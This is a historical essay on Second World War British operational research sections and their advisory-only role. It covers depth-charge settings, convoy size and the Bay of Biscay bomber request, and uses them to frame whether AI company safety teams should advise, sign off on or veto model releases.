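# Scientific advice without executive authority: the wartime rule and the question of a veto for AI safety teams

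## The wartime rule: scientists recommend, commanders decide

Operational research is the scientific study of operations, using their records, to help those in charge make better decisions. It took shape in Britain just before and during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force, and then the Army and the Royal Navy, brought in civilian scientists to find out how well patrols, interceptions and bombing raids were working. In the RAF, most of these scientists worked in small groups called operational research sections (ORS), each based at a military headquarters. Their role was advisory. A section could study records, question crews and recommend changes, but it could not order or block an action. The commander kept executive authority, meaning the power to give the order and the duty to answer for its result.

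Other organisations that rely on specialists to find faults in their plans have since had to choose between this arrangement and one that gives the specialists more power. In spaceflight, some engineers have had the power to refuse a launch. Companies that develop AI employ safety teams to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to assess the safeguards, and they must decide what a team may do when it has concerns about a release. The team may only advise, it may hold a sign-off, which is a required approval that only a named superior can override, or it may hold a veto, which the person in charge cannot override alone. The British sections are a good place to begin because they worked under the advisory rule for years, in several commands and under commanders with very different temperaments.

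### From radar to the operations room

The practice grew out of work on radar. In 1936 Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the Air Ministry's scientific committee on air defence, prompted a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, to work out at Biggin Hill how fighters could use radar warnings to meet incoming bombers. In 1938 scientists from the radar research station at Bawdsey were studying how plots from the coastal stations passed through the system and how much information was lost on the way. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the name "operational research" dates from that summer's air exercises and seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, the station's superintendent. During the 1939 exercises the scientists were so useful that Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, head of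 Fighter Command, asked for a section to stay permanently at his headquarters at Stanmore.

Civilians at an operational headquarters were new, and the official history gives three reasons for putting them there. Hardly anyone in uniform understood radar. The RAF's own technical officers cared more about the equipment than about the wider consequences of using it. And the scientists would report what they learned to Bawdsey, where it could improve the next radar set. All three reasons concern putting the scientists' knowledge to use rather than giving them authority.

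Commanders and ministries soon disagreed over whom the scientists served. By the end of 1940 the Stanmore section was nominally under the Air Ministry, but Dowding's successor, Air Marshal Sir Sholto Douglas, insisted that it answer to him for its work, and Coastal and Bomber Commands followed his example. In 1943 the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which developed new equipment and had recruited the sections' staff, tried to reverse this. Its director of scientific research argued that it should appoint and control every scientist working for the Air Ministry. The Air Staff refused, and although the two ministries put off a full settlement until the end of the war, the sections stayed with their commanders. So the scientists who judged how a radar set performed over Germany did not report on that question to the ministry responsible for making it.

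Patrick Blackett, a physicist who would win the Nobel Prize in 1948, had been a naval officer in the First World War and had fought at Jutland. In the autumn of 1940 the general in charge of Britain's anti-aircraft guns made him scientific adviser, and he gathered a team of physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and surveyors that people called "Blackett's Circus". In one of its first inquiries, the team traced the aiming errors of well-adjusted gun radars to the slope of the ground and to metal huts nearby. The remedy was to lay mats of wire netting around the receivers. In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines, and that June he became head of its new ORS. The Army had seven sections at work in Britain and the Middle East by August 1942 (Hansard, 1942). By March 1945 the RAF's commands had 200 scientific officers doing operational research.

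### Blackett's note of 1941

On 16 September 1941 Blackett explained the work to senior staff at the Admiralty. His notes for the talk became "Scientists at the Operational Level", a short paper that circulated widely. According to the Royal Society's catalogue entry for the copy among Blackett's papers, the talk and the paper won him his next post, as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research from 10 December 1941. The paper also led the United States Navy to set up its own group in 1942.

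Blackett described an exchange in which operational staffs give scientists data and "the operational outlook", and the scientists apply their methods to the data to give useful advice. The data are whatever an operations room holds, such as signals, track charts, combat reports and weather. Secrecy kept this material from the laboratories and technical establishments where most government scientists worked, so he argued that it had to be analysed in or near the operations room if it was to be analysed at all.

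Blackett gave two reasons for using scientists when the services had clever specialists of their own. Many questions in war depend on probability and the theory of errors, which scientists are trained in and officers generally are not. The best officers were also already in important executive posts and had no time for detailed analysis. The second reason assumes that the executive posts belong to officers, and concerns who else is available to do the analysis.

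In the method Blackett described, the section first analyses the records of an operation, for instance six months of air attacks on U-boats, as quantitatively as it can. It then "explains" the results, by which he meant relating them numerically to other operational facts and to the known performance of the weapons. Only after that does it consider what change of tactics might do better. He thought that collecting the facts was enormously important in itself, because staffs often did not know what their own operations were achieving. He did not want the section chasing "hot news" unless specifically asked to.

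One of his examples shows what the training was for. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. Operations then yield two successes for A and four for B. Is B the better weapon? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *x* hits in a period when the average is *m*:

P(*x*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*x* / *x*!

Suppose that crews used both weapons equally often and that the department was right that A was 50 per cent more effective than its rival. Each success then has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to A, and the probability that A gets two or fewer of the six is 0.4⁶ + 6(0.6)(0.4⁵) + 15(0.6²)(0.4⁴), or about 0.18. If the two weapons were equally good, the probability would be about 0.34. Six successes are therefore weak evidence about which weapon is better, and a commander who withdrew A because of them might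 well be discarding the better weapon while believing that he was acting on hard experience.

Blackett wrote that the scientist very often finds that common sense was right, and can then back officers' existing views with numbers that give crews more confidence in their tactics. When two views are in dispute, the scientist may be able to replace "A is best" and "B is best" with a statement that A is better by a certain amount in January and worse by a certain amount in June. The paper's best-known phrase comes from this discussion, where Blackett says that numerical thinking can help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

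Blackett wanted the section to be an integral part of its command, with several duties besides analysis. It was to write periodical reports and, secrecy permitting, see that they reached the squadrons, so that the men flying the sorties learned from them. It was to help when a new device entered service, because he regarded the first months of use as an extension of the trials. Sometimes it could arrange with the controllers for operations to be flown in a way that would clear up a doubtful point. It was also to help the command state what new equipment it needed, by explaining "the operational facts of life" to the technical establishments and the technical possibilities to the staff, but he added that it should never be the only channel between the two.

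### Putting the rule into words

Blackett called what the scientists supplied "advice" and concentrated on showing that it was worth having. Others, writing later in the war, came closer to defining its limits. Harold Larnder, an engineer who had led the Stanmore section and then took over the one at Coastal Command, wrote in June 1943 that a section's deductions should "serve to guide" commanders-in-chief and their staffs. He added that it was primarily for the commander-in-chief to decide the nature and scope of the section's work.

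Sir George Thomson, a physicist who became the Air Ministry's first scientific adviser in November 1943, put the rule more bluntly. He belonged to the Joint Technical Warfare Committee, which was formed that same month and brought the services' scientific advisers together with senior officers. He said the committee should produce definite pieces of data, not draw up detailed plans, "much less to try and fight a General's battle for him". The *ORG Summary Report* (1945), from the American navy's Operations Research Group, describes the group's output as mainly written documents for naval officers, which suggested action or gave technical background "in order that the officer can reach some decision".

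The Air Ministry's historians concluded that senior scientists were in a position to influence operations powerfully, but "rarely, if ever" acted in any other than an advisory capacity and left responsibility for decisions to the staff officer. The finding is strong, but it covers only the RAF and rests mainly on accounts that the sections wrote about themselves after the war. At lower levels, the line between advising and deciding was less clear. In the first months of the war, civilian scientists kept a continuous watch in the Filter Room at Stanmore, where staff combined radar reports into a single picture of the sky. They helped to supervise officers who had had little training. Some also did filtering themselves, and for long spells decided what height to assign to an incoming raid, which went beyond advice in the ordinary sense. The RAF later gave these duties to officers of the Women's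 Auxiliary Air Force. The scientists did not acquire a recognised power to order or stop an operation, either in the Filter Room or elsewhere.

Under the rule, scientists could also raise problems that officers had not asked about. Blackett recalled that "the really vital problems were found by the operations research groups themselves", as quoted in the Naval Submarine League's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. Some officers wanted the scientists to have a narrower role; Air Marshal Sir John Slessor wanted them to "stick to their lasts". But an adviser who may only answer questions depends on his superior to know what the problems are, and Blackett's note had started from the observation that superiors often did not.

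### Rank and the commander's door

The head of a section could not give orders, so he needed another way to get a hearing. At home commands he normally held the civil service grade of Principal Scientific Officer, equivalent to a wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches whose work he examined. Most of the scientists thought this was wrong and wanted equal rank. In compensation, the head of the section was also Scientific Adviser to the Air Officer Commanding-in-Chief, who led the whole command, and could go to him directly whenever he needed to. He could therefore report an unwelcome finding without going through the branch he was criticising.

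The right was only as useful as the commander allowed. His attitude largely determined how well scientists and staff worked together, and the official history found the Coastal Command section more closely linked to its operational branches than the one at Fighter Command. Access to the commander also did not guarantee that scientists could see the records, attend the meetings and question the people on whom a decision depended. In its early days, the Coastal Command section had no representative at the meeting that decided to continue developing a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The historians judged that decision "almost certainly a mistake". In 1943 the RAF moved Fighter Command's section from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches. The section kept its right to advise, but it lost touch with what was going on and its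 work soon fell below standard. It later returned to the headquarters.

Opinion was also divided on whether the scientists should wear uniform. Many thought that civilian status protected a scientist's impartiality. Fighter Command's head of section disagreed. He argued that senior officers would listen to any expert who knew his job, and that absorbing the scientists into the service would have solved many problems with pay, transport and compensation for injury. Overseas, scientists wore uniform and held honorary commissions, but the head of the Mediterranean section said that uniform brought none of the privileges people supposed. He said it also made it harder to talk on equal terms with the airmen below officer rank who knew what had gone wrong with an aircraft or a bombsight.

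### Larnder's court jester

Larnder's paper of June 1943, a set of office instructions for the Coastal Command section, shows the rule at work in detail. A section's "absolute and paramount duty" was to serve its own command. It could report on request or on its own initiative. Every report needed a definite object, such as provoking action or establishing whether existing measures were producing the expected results. If the object was to provoke action, the author should estimate the return. A long report should open with a summary in four parts: the purpose, the method and an assessment of the findings' reliability, the conclusions, and the recommendations.

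Larnder allowed great freedom in drafts that stayed inside the command. They could be forcefully worded and cover almost any subject, so long as the author meant them as honest, constructive criticism. He wrote that an ORS enjoyed "the one supreme privilege of the court jester of old", in that it could say what would be lèse-majesté, an insult to the sovereign, from anybody else. He thought scientists should use this privilege on occasion and never abuse it.

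A jester could mock the king because nobody could mistake him for a rival and because he did it at court, under the king's protection. Larnder provided similar protection for scientists. A report to high authority was to go up with comments from the branches concerned, so that the commander could study the criticism and the reply together. He expected the scientist to have consulted those branches so thoroughly beforehand that they would have little left to say. He remarked that an author who believed in his own special training could surely not believe himself omniscient.

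This freedom applied only within the command. Except by special permission, no report could circulate elsewhere without a covering letter from the air staff. If the letter did not on the whole support the findings, the section had to consider that it had failed, since it had not convinced its own command on an important point. The commander-in-chief or, in his absence, his senior air staff officer gave final approval. Larnder gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use some piece of equipment and also finds that Coastal Command has consistently used it poorly. He said other commands should hear about the method, but in a version rewritten so that no reader could infer the failure.

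This arrangement made sense, because a commander who expected his mistakes to appear in another headquarters' files would have had every reason to keep the section away from them. But it meant that another command making the same mistake would learn the right method without learning how easily, or for how long, competent crews had gone on using the wrong one. The rule also left a scientist no recognised way to take a serious disagreement beyond his own commander. The Operational Research Centre, the Air Ministry office that distributed the sections' reports, had no authority over the sections and would hold back a report from wider circulation if the commander-in-chief asked.

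### Blackett's test of 1950

After the war, Blackett proposed that a scientific adviser should recommend only what he would do himself if he held command, and should otherwise keep silent. The rule appears in a 1950 paper from the first issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*, listed as "The Scope of Operational Research" in *The Origins of OR*, a guide by INFORMS, the American professional society for the field.

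To apply the test, the scientist imagines being responsible for the order, as the commander would be. He will not have to write to the families if a new tactic goes wrong, so it is easy for him to be bold with other people's crews. If he calculates that a change would sink 10 per cent more submarines, he can recommend it only if he would still give the order after considering the training, the weather, the other demands on the aircraft and the chance that his figures are wrong. He need not be certain, because commanders regularly have to act without certainty. If he is only fairly sure, he may still recommend the change, provided that he would order it with the same confidence if he were the commander.

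This test has two awkward consequences. To judge what he would do in command, the scientist needs to know much of what the commander knows, including plans and constraints unrelated to his statistics, so the test is only as good as his access to that information. He may also stay silent about something disturbing because he doesn't know what he would do about it, though a commander would surely want to hear of it. Larnder's form of report suggests a way round this second problem because it separates conclusions from recommendations. An author can state what he has found and how far he trusts it, and leave the recommendations blank. If scientists withhold their findings as well, the test protects the commander from rash advice but also deprives him of some early warnings.

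### Three defences, and what each predicts

The people who worked under the rule defended it, or can be read as defending it, on grounds of responsibility, candour and access. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different claims about how organisations behave, so one can hold where another fails.

The defence from responsibility is that the commander alone answers for the result, and he has to weigh things that nobody can count, such as the fatigue of crews, the needs of another front, or the effect of a retreat on morale. Slessor had this in mind when he wrote that "strategy by slide rule" could supplement a commander's judgement but never replace it. If a scientist could stop an operation, the commander would have to answer for a decision he had not made. This argument is much weaker against a sign-off than against a veto, because a commander who may override a refusal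 still makes the decision and answers for it.

If the defence of the rule is right, commanders who rejected advice should mostly have done so for reasons the scientists' calculations did not cover, and events should fairly often have proved them right. On matters of plain measurement, such as the depth at which a charge explodes, they should have accepted the scientists' figures. It would count against the defence if commanders overrode those figures without better measurements of their own, or if a commander who did so and was wrong never had to answer for it, since the duty to answer is supposed to make him careful.

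Under the advisory rule, crews and mechanics had to be frank with the scientists, even about things they would rather have kept quiet, and the scientists had to tell the commander things he would rather not hear. The argument is that people talk freely to someone who cannot overrule or punish them, and that a commander will tolerate blunt criticism from someone who cannot take his decision away. A visit to a night-fighter squadron at Hunsdon in July 1943 offers some support for the first claim. A party from the Fighter Command section noted what every maintenance man was doing at quarter-hour intervals. Workers commonly resent such scrutiny, but the squadron accepted the recorders as part of the station. The Air Ministry's account attributes this to the party's tact, however, and does not mention its lack of power.

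The second half is more doubtful. A section that depends on one commander to hear its advice, circulate its reports and keep it at headquarters has reasons to be tactful as well as frank. If the defence is right, advisers without power will report failures that the command's own officers have missed or passed over, and will keep doing so when the findings are unwelcome. If they or intermediate officers soften the reports instead, their lack of power has not made the advice more candid. The defence also implies that when specialists have the power to refuse, people will start to bring them polished evidence and keep doubts from them.

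Access is the most practical of the three grounds. A scientific section that threatens nobody is given access, and so learns what it needs to know. On this view, scientists would keep their access while they only advise, and begin to lose it when they push a policy of their own or seem to be taking over the decision. Giving them the power to block plans would probably reduce their access further, since anyone with a plan to protect would have a motive to show them as little as possible.

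The opposite prediction is also reasonable, and the case of the 600-pound bomb is some evidence for it. Nobody at Coastal Command needed the section's agreement, so the meeting could go ahead without the section, and there is no sign that anyone was hiding anything. When a signature is required, whoever wants it has to send the papers and answer questions about them. If organisations generally behave this way, specialists who can refuse a launch should see more than advisers do, at least on paper, and when advisers miss a decision, it should most often be because no one thought to invite them.

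## Depth charges and convoy size: advice that commanders accepted

Measurement could settle how deep Coastal Command's depth charges should explode. In 1941 the command's aircraft attacked U-boats mainly with 250-pound charges, dropping several at a time in a line called a stick. Crews commonly set the charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, and the attacks rarely sank a U-boat.

### Williams and the depth setting

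A U-boat that saw an aircraft coming would dive, and the aircraft arrived overhead on average about 50 seconds after the boat disappeared. Planners estimated how deep the boat could go in that time and chose the deep setting to match. But McCue points out in a review of *Blackett's War* that the boat could also move sideways meanwhile, so crews had to scatter their charges widely in the hope of catching it.

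E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. About 1 per cent had ended in a definite sinking and 2.5 per cent in a probable one, while another 15 per cent had done some damage. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the crew could still see the U-boat or had lost sight of it less than 15 seconds earlier. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer, because the pilot still knew roughly where it was.

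On those figures, the 40 per cent of attacks made on visible or barely submerged boats offered nearly nine-tenths of the possible kills (0.4 × 10 = 4, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the rest). Yet the charges exploded too deep to do these boats much harm. Experiments suggested that an explosion would almost certainly sink a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet, its lethal radius, so a charge that exploded at 100 feet was too far from any boat less than 80 feet down. The charges exploded at the right depth only for boats the pilot could no longer see, and he had to guess where those were.

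Williams proposed giving up on boats that had gone deep, setting the charges to explode near the surface and dropping them in a tighter pattern. Much of this was already known. A paper of December 1939 had made the same point about surfaced boats, and according to the Air Ministry the command's own air staff understood the importance of such targets, but the settings had not changed accordingly. Williams added a count of how often good targets appeared and an estimate of their value.

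The command accepted the argument but could not make the change by itself. A shallower explosion needed a new pistol, the device that fires the charge at a chosen depth. According to Lancaster University's account, the setting came down to 50 feet by the end of 1941. Because of fuse errors, charges could still explode at about 65 feet, too deep for their 20-foot lethal radius to reach a surfaced boat. A pistol that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. The section also pressed for a stronger explosive, but the Admiralty controlled the supply and gave absolute priority to torpedoes and to Hedgehog, a ship-mounted anti-submarine mortar. Depth charges filled with Torpex, the improved explosive, did not reach the command until April 1942.

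Coastal Command could act much faster when it could fix the problem itself. Early in 1942 the section compared the ranges at which different squadrons' radar picked up targets, and found that No. 502 Squadron's were much worse than the rest. Within six weeks the command had withdrawn the squadron from operations to re-equip it.

It is harder to say how much the new depth setting achieved. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives the popular version, in which the setting went from 100 feet to 25 and the success rate rose two to four times "as soon as this was done". The dates don't fit such a simple account. Lancaster University reports that 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat in the second half of 1942. That is twice the combined rate of definite and probable sinkings in Williams's sample, or seven times the rate of definite ones, so the size of the improvement depends heavily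 on whether one counts the probable sinkings.

Torpex also complicates the comparison, since it came into use only three months before the 25-foot pistol. The chance that a U-boat lies partly within the lethal sphere varies as the cube of the radius. If Torpex lengthened the radius by a fifth, it would have raised the kill rate by nearly three-quarters without any change of depth. Comparisons that go back to 1939 make the change in depth look even more effective, because Coastal Command began the war with a very weak 100-pound bomb. The historian Colin Baxter recounts how one of its aircraft mistakenly hit the British submarine *Snapper* at the base of the conning tower and broke four light bulbs.

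By 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, against 2 or 3 per cent in 1941, but crews had by then also improved their aim and equipment. The section claimed only part of the credit, which it shared with the naval staff at the command's headquarters. No practical increase in explosive power would have let a charge sink a surfaced boat from 100 feet below it, and this is better evidence for the shallow setting than the percentages are.

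The same reasoning appears in a tactical instruction that Coastal Command issued to its pilots. Coastal Command told them that depth charges were most unlikely to succeed if the U-boat had been under for more than 30 seconds when they exploded, and that they should not usually attack after that. It allowed exceptions, for instance when the boat was threatening a convoy or the aircraft was near the end of its sortie, and told pilots to use their own judgement. Advice that had started as a statistical report reached pilots as guidance on the odds of success, and it left the decision to the pilot, who could see the convoy.

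### The size of convoys

At the Admiralty, Blackett's new group was supposed to measure how well warships and aircraft protected convoys. Shipping losses in the autumn of 1942 were crippling, and more air cover might not arrive in time, so the group looked for something the navy could change quickly. While doing this work, Blackett realised that the number of merchant ships in a convoy might matter as much as its protection.

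The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It thought about 40 ships was the best size and did not allow more than 60. It also had a rough rule that a convoy of *N* merchant ships needed 3 + *N*/10 escorts, though nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from. Blackett noticed that the rule did not fit the belief about size. Three convoys of 20 ships would need five escorts each, or 15 in total, but a single convoy of 60 would need only nine. The rule therefore implied that a ship in a large convoy needed less protection.

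The group then compared losses over the previous two years, according to a Weapons and Warfare account that draws on Blackett's own. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, while larger convoys, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 of a ship per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so U-boats had gained nothing from the extra targets in a larger convoy.

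*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of an American naval report on the campaign against submarines, gives similar figures for 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each, and those of 30 to 49 and of 50 to 69 lost 1.0. All three groups averaged between 6.4 and 6.8 escorts, so stronger protection for the large convoys does not explain the result. According to the chapter, however, losses in studies of this kind were too few for unquestionable statistical significance.

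Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, and his group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, drawing partly on interrogations of captured U-boat crewmen. The group divided a merchant ship's risk into the chances that a U-boat would sight the convoy, that it would then get through the escorts, and that once inside it would sink that particular ship. Large and small convoys were almost equally likely to be sighted. A U-boat's chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

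The perimeter matters because merchant ships fill an area while escorts guard its edge. If the spacing between ships and the convoy's shape stay the same, doubling the number of ships doubles the area but increases the perimeter only by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.41. McCue says that Blackett based his recommendation on the statistics and that another analyst supplied this reasoning only afterward.

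Suppose that 80 ships have to cross. They can sail as two convoys of 40, each with the seven escorts the old rule prescribes, or as one convoy of 80. Let the perimeter of a 40-ship convoy be one unit, and suppose that such a convoy loses one ship on an average crossing. The large convoy's perimeter is 1.41 units, so it needs about ten escorts to keep the same number per unit, which leaves four for other work. If all 14 go with it, the screen is about 41 per cent denser. The last column of the table also assumes, as *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) does in stating the argument, that a U-boat's chance of getting through falls in proportion as the density rises.

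| | Two convoys of 40 | One convoy of 80, ten escorts | One convoy of 80, 14 escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts per unit of perimeter | 7 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Expected sinkings | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Share of the 80 ships lost | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.9% |

Most of the gain comes from having one convoy for the U-boats to find instead of two. The example treats the two sizes as equally easy to sight, but the American analysts assumed that the range at which a submarine detects a convoy grows with the cube root of the convoy's size. Doubling the size would then cut the total number of contacts by 37 per cent rather than half. Expected sinkings in the middle column would be about 1.26, so the large convoy would still be much safer.

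Larger convoys also delayed shipping. Ships had to wait longer in port for a convoy to assemble, and more of them arrived at once to be unloaded. In the American chapter's hypothetical example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. Its cycle lengthens from 25 days to 30, so it carries a sixth less cargo over the year. An admiral would have had to weigh that loss against the ships saved, which he could not have done by comparing sinkings alone.

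### From finding to order

Before settling on a recommendation, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross to America. This was a version of the test he published in 1950. He decided on a large convoy. By his account, "some weeks of earnest argument" followed at the Admiralty, which issued new orders in the spring of 1943. Convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

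The scientists and the navy took much longer to reach the question of convoy size than to settle it. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023), first published as essays in 1995 and 1996, argued that the relation between size and safety could have been found early in 1942. Waters, a former historian on the naval staff, had worked with records printed in 1918. They showed that Mediterranean convoys, which averaged 7.5 ships, lost ships at twice the rate of Atlantic convoys, which averaged 15. Waters believed that these records were in the basement below Blackett's team the whole time, and that the scientists could have found the relation from them in hours.

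That seems optimistic, since Waters had puzzled over the same loss rates for several years until W. E. Dawson, a physicist in the building, suggested looking at convoy size. The records were useful only to someone who thought to check this. Waters also found a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by a Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, which the navy had printed early in 1918 and then ignored. Blackett had an office in the Admiralty and could keep arguing his case for weeks, whereas Appleyard was relying on a printed paper.

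The American chapter's figures for August 1942 to January 1943 allow a rough estimate of how many ships were lost because of the delay. In those six months 94 North Atlantic convoys, averaging 39 ships each, lost 117 ships. If the same ships had sailed in convoys averaging 54, there would have been about 68 convoys and, at the same loss per convoy, about 84 sinkings. The difference is 33 ships, or a little more than one a week. The estimate could be too high, because U-boats with fewer convoys to chase might have gathered in greater numbers around each. But it suggests that the weeks of argument led to the loss of a handful of ships, perhaps more if they ran into the very bad month of March 1943, and that the months before anyone asked the question led to the loss of far more. Being able to block the Admiralty's plans would not have helped Blackett during those earlier months, because he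 did not yet know that the plans were wrong.

Seeing the records and being in the rooms where officers used them did help. HistoryNet describes an earlier example from April 1941, when Blackett visited the navy's command centre in Liverpool. He used a wall chart of known U-boat positions to work out, on the back of an envelope, that Coastal Command's aircraft should have been sighting four times as many U-boats as they were. U-boat lookouts were evidently seeing the aircraft first, partly because many of the aircraft still had the black undersides of night bombers. HistoryNet credits Blackett with discovering that white paint was the remedy. According to the Air Ministry's history, however, one of the command's groups had already asked that spring to paint its aircraft light blue underneath, and the section encouraged the experiments that led to white.

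The case for large convoys also depended on how the Germans fought. Lloyd and colleagues describe two wartime studies in which Royal Navy researchers asked what would happen if a U-boat pack stayed outside the screen and fired salvoes of long-range torpedoes at the whole mass of ships, instead of trying to slip inside. A large, dense convoy would then be a better target, and the number of ships sunk would start to depend on the convoy's size. The historians' computer simulation supports the wartime analysis. The Germans never adopted the tactic, but if they had, the Admiralty could have gone back to smaller convoys within a few sailings.

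### The 600-pound bomb

At Coastal Command, the argument about weapons continued after the change to a shallower setting. Attacks were still disappointing in late 1942. The air staff wanted a bigger, more destructive bomb, while the section wanted more small ones, to produce more explosions along the same length of a stick of bombs. Neither side knew how accurately crews were aiming, and the section began measuring this from photographs taken during attacks.

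Crews claimed typical aiming errors of about 20 yards along the line of attack and 10 yards to the side, and the air staff accepted these figures. The photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line and about half that to the side, with the sticks of depth charges centred about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Pilots were following the training manuals' instruction to aim ahead of a moving U-boat, but they were aiming too far ahead.

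With errors that large, a short stick could easily miss. Six charges dropped 36 feet apart cover 180 feet, or 90 feet on either side of the centre, while the typical error was at least 150 feet. At 100 feet apart they cover 500 feet. The section recommended the wider spacing and calculated that it would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. Coastal Command accepted this in March 1943 and issued the report as a tactical memorandum. In 1941 Williams had wanted the charges closer together, but better measurements led the section to reverse that part of its advice. To follow the new advice, the command only had to change the interval at which crews released the charges.

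The command had earlier decided, without involving the section, to develop a 600-pound bomb in place of the depth charge, and that decision was much harder to undo. A load of 3,000 pounds could be five of these bombs, 12 depth charges or 30 bombs of 100 pounds. If crews could reliably place a weapon within 20 yards, five large explosions had some merit. If they were missing by 50 or 60 yards, more explosions over a longer stretch of water gave a better chance. The official historians thought that even a 100-pound bomb would have been a better substitute, which is surprising given what happened to *Snapper*, though they added that the command needed neither bomb. The depth charge remained the best weapon of its type until the end of the war.

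Attendance would not have guaranteed that the section got its way. Even on questions of measurement, the command sometimes hesitated or took only part of the advice. The section found that aircraft searching with an early type of radar gained little from flying above 2,000 feet. It argued over this with the radar research establishment and the command's signals branch until German countermeasures changed the problem in the autumn of 1942. Later, the section and a group of Cambridge psychologists both concluded that radar operators should never watch their screens for more than half an hour at a time. Operators had been watching for well over an hour on average, and the command settled on 45 minutes.

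Still, circumstances favoured the recommendations that succeeded. Officers and scientists both wanted to sink U-boats and save merchant ships, and neither the new depth setting nor the larger convoys took aircraft away from another command, as the scientists' plan for the Bay of Biscay would have done. Reports of attacks and convoy losses came in continually, so the services would soon have noticed a bad change and could have reversed it without scrapping a weapon. A commander therefore risked little by trying the advice, and the scientists did not need the power to compel him.

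The new bomb needed a long commitment before anyone could judge it in action. In this case, requiring the section's signature might have forced the air staff to hear its objection in time. But giving the section the power to block weapons outright would also have been risky. In 1941 it was promoting a low-level bombsight that failed, and it was pessimistic about the Mark III, the only sight of its kind that eventually worked.

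## The request for 190 more bombers in 1943

U-boats based in western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic and again to return home. They had to surface during the crossing to recharge their batteries, and Coastal Command's aircraft tried to catch them when they did. In the autumn of 1942, the Germans fitted their boats with a search receiver that detected an aircraft's radar early enough for the boat to dive. Weapons and Warfare reports that over the following months aircraft made only 22 attacks on some 290 boats passing through the Bay. Since June the command had lost about 16 aircraft for every U-boat it sank there.

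A new radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres was expected to change this, since the German receiver could not detect it. The scientists concluded that the command would need so many aircraft to exploit this advantage while it lasted that much of the force would have to come from Bomber Command, which was using its heavy bombers against German cities.

### From crossings to kills

E. J. Williams, who had worked out the new depth setting, set down the theory in two reports of 1942, before he too moved to the Admiralty. He began with the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile, which he called their density. In the Air Ministry's notation, the number of sightings *u* is

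*u* = *a* × *h* × *S* × *D*

where *a* is the aircraft's speed, *h* the hours flown, *D* the density of surfaced boats, and *S* the width of the strip of sea that a crew effectively searches. If crews detected every boat within a range *R* on either side, *S* would be 2*R*. In practice lookouts missed some boats and others dived first, so the section worked out *S* from past operations.

Suppose one U-boat is on the surface in a stretch of sea 300 miles by 120, or 36,000 square miles. An aircraft that flies at 120 miles an hour and searches a strip six miles wide covers 720 square miles an hour, so crews can expect one sighting for every 50 hours they fly. Doubling either the hours flown or the number of boats on the surface should double the sightings. The method suited the Bay because the Admiralty had good estimates of the traffic, from radio direction-finding among other sources. At times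 the section could estimate the density of U-boats to within about 20 per cent.

Stephen Raushenbush, an American economist with no background in tactics, extended the calculation from sightings to sinkings. The United States Navy had sent him to London in December 1942. He studied a captured U-boat to learn how long it could stay submerged and how long it took to recharge. He assumed that 150 boats would enter the Bay each month and take about 76 hours to cross, so that about 16 would be there at any time. Each would have to surface once for roughly seven hours, and then again briefly.

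Raushenbush wanted 260 long-range aircraft with the new radar, 160 more than he counted as available. At 7.5 sorties each, they would fly 1,950 sorties a month. He expected them to make 270 attacks, an average of 1.8 on each boat, and to sink at least 25 boats. That implies a little over 9 per cent of attacks would sink a boat, only modestly better than the 7 per cent of late 1942. The more ambitious assumption was that aircraft would attack nearly every boat, and many of them twice. Over four months, he expected them to sink 100 U-boats and damage 136.

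Williams's plan for the Admiralty also needed 260 aircraft, but he put the shortage at 190. He expected 22 sinkings a month and wanted the offensive to last a year. The Admiralty told ministers that the American plan gave "striking and independent support" to its own. The support was not very independent, because Raushenbush had used the British scientists' data and Williams had guided his work. Any mistake in the two men's shared assumptions would have appeared in both plans.

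Raushenbush attached two conditions to his forecast. The offensive had to begin before the Germans built a receiver for the new radar, which the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt thought would take them two or three months at most. It also had to begin at full strength, because Raushenbush believed a force well below the necessary size would achieve disproportionately little.

### The replies

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the foundations of the arithmetic "somewhat speculative", though he did not directly challenge the arithmetic itself. Patrols in the Bay had produced little so far, and he expected the Germans to counter the new radar very easily. He preferred to use aircraft to protect threatened convoys or, better still, to bomb German cities. He allowed that the plan might make an "interesting experiment".

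Air Marshal Sir John Slessor, who had taken over Coastal Command in February, also put convoys first. In a paper of 22 March he proposed giving the Bay whatever aircraft were left over. On 24 March Churchill's Anti-U-boat Committee, which brought together ministers and service chiefs, postponed discussion of this paper and Raushenbush's plan for a week so that Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Harris, head of Bomber Command, could reply. By then the Admiralty had added its own request for 190 bombers.

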